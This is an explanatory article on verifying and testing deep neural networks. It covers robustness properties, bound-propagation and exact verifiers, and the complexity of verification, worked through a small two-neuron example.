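# Verification and testing of deep neural networks: proofs, counterexamples and what the surveys say

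## What verification and testing each establish about a neural network

Verification and testing are the two main ways to check how a deep neural network behaves before people rely on it. Verification takes a precise statement about the network and tries either to prove it for every input in some region or to find an input for which it is false. Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and looks for wrong outputs. Both come from software and hardware engineering, and they need some adapting for neural networks because nobody writes the rules that a network follows. Training fits those rules to data as a large collection of numbers, and an engineer who reads the numbers can tell very little about what the network will do with a new input.

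According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), the usual way to gain confidence in a network is to evaluate it on a large set of inputs and check whether the outputs are as desired. A network can pass this check and still fail on an input very close to one it handled correctly.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The simplest kind of neural network, a feedforward network, is a function that passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies an activation function to each resulting number. Layer i computes z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), where z_0 is the network's input and σ is the activation function. σ is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A network that sorts inputs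 into classes has one output per class, and the label it assigns is the class with the largest output.

The following network has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output, with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

On the input (0.5, −0.2) the two sums are 0.3 and 0.7, both positive, so y = 1. On (−0.5, 0.2) both sums are negative and y = 0.

The network's true maximum output is 2. Each ReLU either passes its sum through or returns zero, so y has four possible formulas: 0 when both return zero, x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 when only one passes its sum through, and 2·x1 when both do. None of these can exceed 2 while the inputs stay between −1 and 1, and the input (1, 1) reaches 2 because it gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.

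### Properties and verdicts

A property is a statement of the form "for every input x in region X, the output meets condition P". Liu and colleagues write it as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where f is the network and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. In the small network, take X to be the whole square of allowed inputs. Then "y ≤ 2.5" holds because y never exceeds 2, but "y ≤ 1.99" fails at the input (1, 1). An input like this, inside the region but with an output that breaks the condition, is called a counterexample. The input (3, 0) would give y = 6, but it is not a counterexample to "y ≤ 2.5" because it lies outside the region.

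Most research has focused on a property called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x0 that it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every input x within a set distance ε of x0. The distance is usually measured by a norm, so the condition on x is ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε. With the L∞ norm, a frequent choice, each number in the input may change by at most ε. In a photograph, each pixel may get slightly lighter or darker, and all of them may change at once.

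Suppose the small network classifies inputs as "high" when y is above 1 and "low" otherwise. The input (0.2, 0) gives y = 0.4, so its label is "low". With ε = 0.2, x1 can rise to at most 0.4, so y stays at or below 0.8 and local robustness holds. With ε = 0.4, the allowed inputs include (0.6, 0), which gives y = 1.2 and changes the label to "high". Local robustness holds for ε up to 0.3 and fails above that.

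A verification program, or verifier, can return three verdicts: the property holds, it is violated, or the question is undecided. The question may be left undecided because the verifier ran out of time or used an approximation too coarse to settle it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly competition for verifiers, in which each problem includes a network, a property and a time limit.

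Verifiers commonly search for a counterexample to a property, so their verdicts can seem reversed to a newcomer (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). For the property "y ≤ 1.99", the query is whether any input in the square gives y above 1.99. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. SAT means that a counterexample exists.

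A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that is violated, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "undecided" is sound. It is harder to build a sound verifier that also settles a useful share of questions. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that recent tools tend to sacrifice completeness, because soundness matters more and large networks would otherwise take too long to verify.

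Terms for verification results are used inconsistently, which can mislead. Meng and colleagues describe a sound method as one that misses no violation but may raise false alarms. Under that definition, a verifier can report "unsafe" merely because its proof attempt failed. Liu and colleagues likewise allow an incomplete solver to return "violated" for a property that holds. If a proof fails and no violating input has been found, the result is better counted as undecided.

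### Why "violated" is easier to check than "holds"

Running the network on the input (1, 1) gives y = 2, which disproves the claim that y ≤ 1.99. It makes no difference whether the input came from a proof tool, a random search or a lucky guess.

No single input can establish "y ≤ 2.5", because the claim covers infinitely many inputs. Dijkstra (1970) made the general argument in *Notes on Structured Programming*, using the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. The number of possible multiplications was finite, at 2^54, but each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

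A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a network has a finite number of possible inputs, but still too many to test them all. The standard 32-bit format has about two billion numbers between −1 and 1, so the two-input example alone has roughly 4.5 billion billion possible input pairs, about 250 times as many as Dijkstra's multiplier. An image classifier has thousands of inputs instead of two.

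The small network also shows that a false claim can pass many tests. The claim "y ≤ 1.99" fails on about a quarter of one per cent of the square, mostly in a thin strip along the edge where x1 = 1. A test of 100 random inputs will miss every failure about 78% of the time, and a test of 1,000 will do so about 8% of the time. The claim "y ≤ 1.999999" fails on only one input in four million, so a million random tests will more likely than not all pass. If they do, they will not distinguish this false claim from the true claim "y ≤ 2", which would pass the same tests.

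Random tests support a weaker claim. If more than about 0.3 per cent of the square broke the property, the chance of 1,000 random tests all passing would be less than 5 per cent. Passing them all is therefore evidence about how common failures are in use, provided that inputs in use arise in the same way as the test inputs did. It does not rule out a rare failure, and it offers little protection against someone who searches for one.

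A verdict of "violated" establishes that at least one bad input exists. As Meng and colleagues point out, such a worst-case answer does not show what percentage of inputs fail. In the small network, "y ≤ 1.99" and "y ≤ 0.5" are both violated, though the first fails almost nowhere and the second fails over more than half of the square.

Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. The four-formula argument above does this on a small scale by bounding y from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. Verifiers do the same for larger networks, so they normally need the network's weights, not just the ability to run it.

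The asymmetry also affects how researchers settle disputes between tools. In the verification competition, usually nobody knows the right answers beforehand. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation. It must supply the input that causes the violation, and the organisers run the network on that input themselves. They could hardly demand similar evidence from a tool that answers "holds" unless it also wrote out a proof that another program could check. Rounding makes this test slightly less reliable, because an input that barely breaks a limit on one machine may not break it on another.

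### What testing looks for

Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, define testing as any activity designed to reveal bugs, where a bug is any imperfection that makes existing behaviour differ from required behaviour. A round of testing therefore either finds a bug or finds none, and finding none does not establish that the required behaviour holds.

Testers need a way to decide whether an output is correct, called a test oracle. For "y ≤ 1.99", the oracle simply compares the output with 1.99. Checking a network that recognises tumours in scans is much harder, because someone has to know the correct answer for every scan in the test, and people build such networks for scans whose answers they do not yet know. Zhang and colleagues consider this "oracle problem" particularly severe for machine learning.

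Testers can use the idea behind local robustness to get an oracle without asking an expert about every input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines an oracle under which a test input should have the same label as any input within a set distance whose label is known to be correct. The tester can then generate thousands of slightly altered images and check them all automatically. This assumes that small changes never alter the right answer.

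Testing cannot prove that a network has a property. Its main appeal is that running even a very large network once takes little computation, while proving something about all of its behaviour may not be feasible. Huang and colleagues describe testing as giving up provable guarantees to reduce computation, with the aim of finding bugs or supporting an assurance case, the structured argument that a manufacturer presents to a safety regulator.

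A verifier takes a finished network as given, but testing, as Zhang and colleagues use the term, also covers the training data, the training program and the underlying software library, and it can continue after release on live inputs. Testing also exercises the program that will actually run, including its rounding errors, while proof tools often treat the network as exact arithmetic on real numbers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which lays the foundations for a new version of the standard language for writing down properties, describes this mismatch as a well-known challenge.

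### Adversarial attacks and falsification

Some methods fall between broad testing and proof because they search hard for one specific failure. Falsification is the search for a counterexample to a stated property, with no attempt to prove the property. An adversarial attack is a search, usually guided by gradients, for a small change to an input that changes the network's answer. When the property is local robustness, the two are nearly the same task.

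Falsification methods differ from ordinary testing because they direct the search for counterexamples. In *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, Das and Mohalik (2021) use the property being tested to guide the search. For example, to violate a condition that one output stays below some limit, their program looks for inputs that increase that output. It also uses earlier results to narrow the search region, whereas random testing does not use its failed attempts to choose new inputs.

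In the small network, a gradient search against "y ≤ 1.99" could start at (0.2, 0). Both ReLUs are active there and y = 2·x1, so the gradient points towards larger x1. The search reaches the edge of the square, where y = 2, within a few steps, whereas random sampling needs about 400 attempts on average. The same search fails from (−0.5, 0) because both ReLUs return zero at and around that point, which makes the gradient zero. A quarter of the square is flat in this way. Practical attacks restart from many points for reasons like this, and Das and Mohalik avoid gradients, partly because a ReLU network does not have one everywhere.

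The failed search from (−0.5, 0) establishes nothing about the property, and the same is true whenever a falsifier finds no counterexample. Das and Mohalik state that nobody can conclude the network is safe when their program stops without finding one. They call the program "sound but not complete", where "sound" means that any counterexample it reports is real. For a verifier, "sound" means that it reports "holds" only when the property is true, and a falsifier never gives that verdict. A reader who misses this difference in meaning could mistake an attack tool for a proof tool.

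Falsification can end with a counterexample, as verification can, or with nothing found, as testing can. Das and Mohalik recommend using it first to find violated properties quickly, then giving the rest, which tend to be harder, to a complete verifier. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, a 2026 paper, identifies robust but difficult cases, where the verifier has to prove that no counterexample exists, as the harder and more informative test of a tool.

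### When the property is not what people wanted

Verification compares a network with a property, and testing compares it with an oracle, both written by a person. If the property leaves out something the user needs, a correct proof of it doesn't show that the network meets that need. For example, the proof that y ≤ 2.5 doesn't show that the small network can tell inputs apart, and the network returns exactly 0 on a quarter of them.

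Nobody can fully specify what most learned systems should do. If a programmer could state precisely which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, there would be little reason to train a network to recognize one. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) says that such models cannot be completely specified and recommends partial specifications, which are conditions that any correct network must at least satisfy. Local robustness is the usual choice because, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), it is well defined even when the intended function is impractical or impossible to describe.

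Robustness has to be a local requirement, because a classifier that was robust around every possible input could never change its answer, and the answer has to change somewhere between a 3 and a 5. The distance ε also has to be chosen carefully. Meng and colleagues note that a result for a negligible ε shows little about real robustness, while a large ε includes inputs so different that a new label would be reasonable.

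Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a correct proof can guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same in cases where it should change. They took a classifier of handwritten digits that was proved to keep its correct answer on 87 per cent of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered images within that limit to make people see a different digit, and asked a group of people to label the results. They counted an alteration as successful if more than 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new digit. Of the alterations made by hand, 88 per cent succeeded, compared with 37 per cent of those made by an automated method. The classifier agreed with the human labellers on only 12 per cent of the hand-made images and 60 per cent of the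 automated ones.

These percentages come from images designed to cause errors, so they do not predict the error rate on ordinary handwriting. A limit of 0.4 also allows very large changes (at 0.5, every image could become the same flat grey), and with a limit of 0.3 the hand-made alterations worked only 26 per cent of the time. But even with a smaller ε, the pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of how similar they look to people. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

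Users may not read a guarantee this narrowly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, include the expectations that people attach to "guaranteed" robustness among the possible security risks of certified models. Testing has the same problem if its oracle uses the same distance. An oracle that expects the label 3 for every image within 0.4 of a known 3 would mark the classifier correct for giving that label to an altered image that nearly everyone reads as a 5.

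## How a verifier proves a property, and what theory says about the cost

The two-neuron network from the previous section is small enough for us to apply the main proof methods by hand. Its two sums are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and its output is y = h1 + h2, where h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2). Since y never exceeds 2, "y ≤ 3" and "y ≤ 2.5" both hold. The method that needs the least computation proves neither, a somewhat better one proves only "y ≤ 3", and proving "y ≤ 2.5" requires a case analysis.

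### Proving a bound on the two-neuron network

The method that needs the least computation computes an interval for each number in the network. Since x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2]. A ReLU turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2], and adding two such intervals gives [0, 4]. Interval bounds therefore prove "y ≤ 4" but leave "y ≤ 3" and "y ≤ 2.5" undecided.

The bound is loose because y could reach 4 only if z1 and z2 were both 2 at the same input, and z1 equals 2 only at (1, 1), where z2 is 0. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each number but not how the numbers depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with these same weights and no ReLUs. There, z1 + z2 equals 2·x1, which stays in [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4].

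Linear relaxation keeps that relation and simplifies the ReLU instead. Between −2 and 2, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so h ≤ z/2 + 1. Using this line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. This proves "y ≤ 3" and falls short of "y ≤ 2.5".

The relaxation can also produce violations that do not exist in the real network. At the input (1, 0), both z1 and z2 are 1, and the relaxation permits h1 = h2 = 1.5, which makes y = 3. The real network gives h1 = h2 = 1, so y = 2, which satisfies the property. Verification researchers call such an input a spurious counterexample because it violates the property in the relaxation but not in the network. Every input on the edge x1 = 1 is spurious. A verifier can detect a spurious counterexample by running the real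 network on it.

Splitting the problem into cases closes the remaining gap. Suppose the verifier first splits on the sign of z1. Where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first ReLU returns zero, so y = h2 ≤ 2, which settles this case. Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly, and only h2 still needs the line. The bound on y becomes 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is still 3 at the corner (1, 1), so the verifier has to split this case again, on the sign of z2. If x1 ≥ x2, both ReLUs pass their sums through and y = 2·x1 ≤ 2. If x1 ≤ x2, the second ReLU returns zero and y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

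The three cases cover the whole square, and y is at most 2 in each, so "y ≤ 2.5" holds. Two ReLUs have four on-off combinations, but the proof needs only three cases because the verifier didn't have to split on the sign of z2 when z1 was negative. On a network with hundreds of ReLUs, a verifier can finish only by skipping combinations in this way.

### Bound propagation: boxes, zonotopes and lines

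The interval calculation is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on a whole set of values at once. It represents the set by a shape that is easy to compute with, here a box. For each output of a layer, the lower bound is the sum of the positive weights times the lower bounds of their inputs and the negative weights times the upper bounds of theirs, plus the bias. The upper bound uses the same formula with the lower and upper input bounds swapped. This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

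A zonotope is a richer shape, formed by adding line segments together. The verifier writes every number in the network as a linear formula in shared symbols, each between −1 and 1, so that terms can cancel. A ReLU whose sign is uncertain adds a new symbol. In the two-neuron network, a suitable formula is h = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where the new symbol e covers the space between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives y = x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper bound matches the one from the linear relaxation, but the lower bound is looser than the plain interval's 0.

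Linear bound propagation works with a pair of lines per neuron. The best-known version is CROWN. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative l and a positive u, Vorobyov and Ilyushin give its two lines as

λ·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. Starting at the output, the program replaces each ReLU with whichever line gives a valid bound, and works backwards through the layers until it has a linear function of the network's inputs. Finding the maximum of a linear function over a box is trivial, since each input simply goes to one end of its range.

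The choice of λ affects how tight the bound is, but not whether it is valid. With slope λ for both neurons, the lower bound in the example is y ≥ 2λ·x1 ≥ −2λ. A slope of 1/2 gives −1, as the zonotope did, and a slope of 0 gives the true minimum, 0. The optimised form, α-CROWN, tunes a separate slope for each neuron by gradient ascent, and it can stop at any time because every setting is sound. Tuning can't help prove "y ≤ 2.5", because both neurons enter y with positive weights, so the upper bound doesn't depend on λ.

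In a deeper network the verifier also needs l and u for the neurons in the middle, and loose values there make the bounds on later layers looser too. To reduce communication between graphics processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds instead of CROWN's for some of the middle neurons in digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. The final bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by nearly 800 in a six-layer one. The bounds stayed sound in both, but those for the six-layer network are unlikely to prove anything useful.

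### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

The constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ z/2 + 1 enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle. A relaxation is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so any convex relaxation that contains this graph must contain the whole triangle. Therefore, 3 is the best upper bound on y that a verifier can prove if it gives each ReLU its own convex relaxation and does not split.

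Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that a broad family of existing methods, including those like CROWN, relaxes neurons separately in this way. They then computed the best bound the family allows on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. This bound closed little of the gap between the robustness verifiers could prove and the robustness attacks failed to disprove.

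A verifier can get past the limit by treating several neurons together. In the example, z1 and z2 cannot both be large, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is true, although neither triangle implies it. Adding this inequality proves "y ≤ 2.5" without splitting. Such inequalities are called cutting planes, and Ladner and colleagues list two methods for finding them among the components of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines most of the techniques in this section. However, the tightest convex relaxation of all the neurons together would give the exact maximum, so computing with it is as hard as solving the original problem.

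### Exact encodings: mixed-integer programs and constraint solvers

Instead of relaxing the ReLU, a verifier can describe it exactly and hand the description to a general solver. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU with l ≤ z ≤ u gets a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

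With a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z. With a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an equivalent encoding and point out that it requires finite bounds on every neuron, which in general are guaranteed only if the property bounds every input.

Solvers for such programs start by letting each switch a take any value between 0 and 1. In the example this leaves h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2 − 2a. Adding the two and halving gives h ≤ z/2 + 1, the line from the linear relaxation. At the spurious point (1, 0) both switches equal 0.75, so neither is on or off. The solver then sets one switch to 0 and then to 1, which is the case split on the sign of z.

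Constraint solvers search for values that satisfy the network's equations but break the property. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, the standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, lets the pair temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and repairs the violations one by one.

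In their worked example, the input x lies between 0 and 1, the output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the program checks whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, which makes y too small, so the program raises y to 0.5. The two ReLU outputs must add up to y, so it raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, which is wrong for an output of 0.5, so the program raises the input to 0.5, and x with it. The other ReLU's input becomes −0.5, for which an output of 0 is correct. All the constraints now hold with x = 0.5, and the program never had to split.

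If a ReLU keeps needing repair, the program splits it into two cases, active (z ≥ 0) and inactive (z ≤ 0). The implementation does this after five repairs. The program closes a case when some variable lies outside its bounds and no other variable can be adjusted to correct it. Planet, which Rüdiger Ehlers published in the same year, combines a solver for true-or-false problems with linear programs that contain the triangle relaxation, so it too mixes exact cases with approximate bounds.

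Katz and colleagues tested their program on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2^300 (about 10^90) on-off combinations. They proved one property for 41 of these networks in roughly 110 hours of computing, using about 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per network. The program ran out of time on the same property for four other networks. It needed far fewer than 2^300 splits because each split tightened the bounds on other neurons. Often, after it had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds fixed the rest.

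They also compared their program with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Theirs answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi answered three, each in about a second, and according to its logs it timed out whenever it had to split. Two of the others answered two queries each, and two answered none. All eight queries had a satisfying input, so the comparison measured how fast the programs could find one, not how fast they could prove that none exists.

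### Branch and bound

The methods so far can all be described as branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound on the output over a region. If the bound proves the property, that region needs no more work. If not, the verifier searches for a counterexample, and if it finds one, it reports "violated" and stops. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats these steps on each part. A mixed-integer solver splits on its switches, and Reluplex splits on its active and inactive cases. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds by linear bound propagation and, according to Ladner and colleagues, also uses a mixed-integer encoding on smaller networks.

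This procedure explains much of the difference in computation between the two definite verdicts. The verifier can stop as soon as it finds one real counterexample, however many regions remain open, but it must close every region before it can return "holds".

Splitting on ReLUs must eventually end, at least in exact arithmetic, because once a case fixes every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is linear there and a linear program gives its exact maximum. But the split helps only if the bounding method is precise enough to use it. In the case x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0, no uncertain ReLU is left, yet plain intervals put both h1 and h2 in [0, 2] and so still give y ≤ 4. Proving the property in that case requires the linear formula y = 2·x1.

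The main alternative is to split the inputs, which can make plain interval arithmetic sufficient for a proof. We can cut the square into four strips, each covering a quarter of the range of x2. In the strip where x2 runs from b to b + 0.5, h1 is at most 1.5 + b and h2 is at most 1 − b, so y ≤ 2.5 in every strip. But strips of width w give y ≤ 2 + w, so proving y ≤ 2.01 takes 200 strips, and no finite number proves y ≤ 2, which splitting on the ReLUs proved with three cases. The number of pieces also multiplies with each further input that needs cutting, so an image with thousands of pixels would be a poor candidate. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe input splitting as suited to control tasks with few inputs.

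Current tools are fast partly because of how they compute bounds inside each case. Each case adds constraints, such as z1 ≤ 0, and solving a separate linear program to use them is slow when there are thousands of cases. β-CROWN, the other half of α,β-CROWN, instead adds the constraints to the linear bound with adjustable multipliers. Suppose we want to know how large x1 can be when both ReLUs in the example are off. The box alone allows x1 = 1. Since z1 and z2 are both at most 0, subtracting half of each from x1 can't lower the value, so x1 ≤ x1 − z1/2 − z2/2. The right-hand side equals 0, which is the correct maximum. The program finds multipliers such as these halves by gradient descent, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once as one large matrix multiplication.

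Some verifiers refine the network instead of the region. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, delete connections to some neurons and let those neurons take any value within their computed bounds. In their small example, the real output is always 0 for x between −1 and 1, while the simplified network can reach 2. The simplified network is enough to prove that the output never reaches 5, but not that it never reaches 1, because it can output 2 at x = 1. This counterexample is spurious, since the real output there is 0. The program then restores some of the deleted connections and tries again, if necessary until it has restored the original network. On image classifiers, this cut the running time of an existing verifier by about 16 per cent on average, a modest gain, and the method can go through several failed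 attempts before it reaches an answer.

### Why the search for a counterexample is NP-complete

Every complete method above can require examining a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that no method is fast on all networks. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Katz and colleagues reported in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange agreed with the result but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

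One half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three listed variables or negated variables to be true. The question is whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses at once. Sälzer and Lange turn any such formula into a network with a single hidden layer, which takes one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and computes

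y = Σ |x_i − 1/2| − Σ ReLU(1 − s_j).

The first sum is over the variables, and each term takes two ReLUs. The second is over the clauses, where s_j is the sum of the inputs in clause j, with x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one.

The first sum reaches its maximum, n/2, only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Each clause subtracts something unless its s_j is at least 1, which for inputs of 0 and 1 means that at least one part of the clause is true. So y can equal n/2 if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

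For example, the clauses "A or B or C" and "not A or B or not C" give a network of eight ReLUs. The input (1, 1, 0) satisfies both clauses, and y reaches its maximum of 1.5. At (0, 0, 0) the first clause fails and y drops to 0.5. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) incurs neither clause penalty, but the first sum is 0 there, so y is also 0. A counterexample to the property "y < 1.5" is therefore a solution of the formula, and a verifier that was fast on every such network would be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

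The original proof by Katz and colleagues has an error in the step that forces inputs to be true or false. It uses the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), where ε is a small tolerance, and assumes that this lies between 0 and ε only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. But when ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0, so an input that is neither true nor false passes. The repaired expression, |x − 1/2| − 1/2, equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

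These networks have one hidden layer and one output, so the problem can be hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange also prove it NP-hard when the weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero), though the networks in that proof have more layers. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem takes polynomial time, because a verifier can go through every on-off combination of the ReLUs and solve a linear program for each.

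The difficulty of verification also depends on the number of inputs. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) bound the number of regions on which a ReLU network is linear. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) such regions. The two-neuron example has four, separated by the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 = x2. For a fixed depth and number of inputs, the bound is polynomial in n, so verifying a property by listing every region takes polynomial time. However, the exponent grows quickly, and with five inputs and six hidden layers it is already 30.

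### Why "holds" has no short certificate in general

The other half of the NP-completeness proof shows that every "violated" verdict has short evidence. The evidence is the counterexample, and checking it means running the network once. The 2017 argument was incomplete because it did not address the counterexample's length. Inputs are real numbers, so a counterexample might need too many digits to write down in reasonable space.

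Sälzer and Lange fixed this gap by instead guessing which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once those are fixed, the network and the property become a linear program of about the same size as the original problem. By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one that needs only polynomially many digits. A violated property therefore always has a counterexample of polynomial length.

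Short evidence can still be hard to find. NP-hardness concerns the search, and finding a rare counterexample may take as long as finding a proof would have.

The natural evidence for a "holds" answer is the finished case analysis, with a bound for each case. This can be very short. In the example, the single line y ≤ x1 + 2 certifies "y ≤ 3", and three such lines certify "y ≤ 2.5". But the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and no known form of evidence stays short for every network. If such evidence always existed, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has short evidence. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

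This concerns the worst case, and a particular true property may well have a compact proof.

### What NP-completeness leaves open

Papers on verification often claim more than the theorem proves. Ostrovsky and colleagues, for instance, write that the problem "becomes exponentially harder as the network size increases". That describes the worst case of the known complete methods. NP-completeness shows only that no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every network if P differs from NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. It doesn't rule out a running time such as 2^√n, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n.

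To claim that exponential time is necessary, researchers had to make a stronger assumption, usually the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the result. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps whose exponent grows like n·log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn for every positive c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a separate refutation. Both companies had their proofs checked in the proof language Lean.

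The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has failed, so lower bounds on verification that assumed it have lost their support. Froese and colleagues had used it to show that listing all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method, in the sense that every algorithm must have the number of inputs in the exponent of its running time. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) had used it for a related question, whether a ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. It showed that no algorithm could settle this in time 2^o(m+d), for a layer with m neurons and d inputs, "unless the ETH fails", so the theorem no longer rules out such an algorithm.

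The lower bounds may still be true, since, as Computational Complexity points out, the failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not make its consequences false. Froese and colleagues also have results that rest on a weaker assumption from parameterized complexity, the study of how running time depends on one chosen quantity, here the number of inputs. The failure of the hypothesis removes an argument for this assumption but does not refute it. These results therefore still follow from the assumption, which now has somewhat less support.

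The refutation also gives no reason to expect faster verifiers. Its algorithm takes SAT formulas as input, and the translation described above turns formulas into networks, not the reverse. Fortnow notes that for other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, the translation into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm gains nothing. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the refutation's parameters that the algorithm is just slow, exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the clause-learning method that practical SAT solvers use.

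P versus NP remains open, and the hardness results that assume P ≠ NP, or a closely related conjecture, are unaffected. The most informative recent result concerns whether hard-to-verify networks are atypical. The network built from a 3-SAT formula has weights like 1 and 1/2 in a precise arrangement that training would never produce, so a little random noise in the weights might make verification easy. Noise does help some algorithms in this way. The simplex method, for example, can be very slow on carefully built problems but is fast on average after small random changes to them.

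Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that adding random noise to a network's parameters does not make verification easy in general. The proof assumes that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all of NP, a common assumption that is independent of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It starts from formulas that either have a satisfying assignment or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. Soltanalian converts each formula of m clauses into a network whose maximum output is at least m/60 above the property's limit in one case and at least m/60 below it in the other. He then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias. The combined effect of the noise also grows with m, but more slowly than the gap, so the correct verdict changes with probability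 at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average over the noise could therefore still distinguish the two kinds of formula.

The theorem covers networks built to be hard to verify and then perturbed. Soltanalian states that it does not show typical trained networks to be hard. The collision-avoidance proofs needed tens of thousands of splits rather than 2^300, which suggests that many trained networks are much easier to verify than the worst case.

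## How testing searches for faulty outputs, and whether coverage measures help

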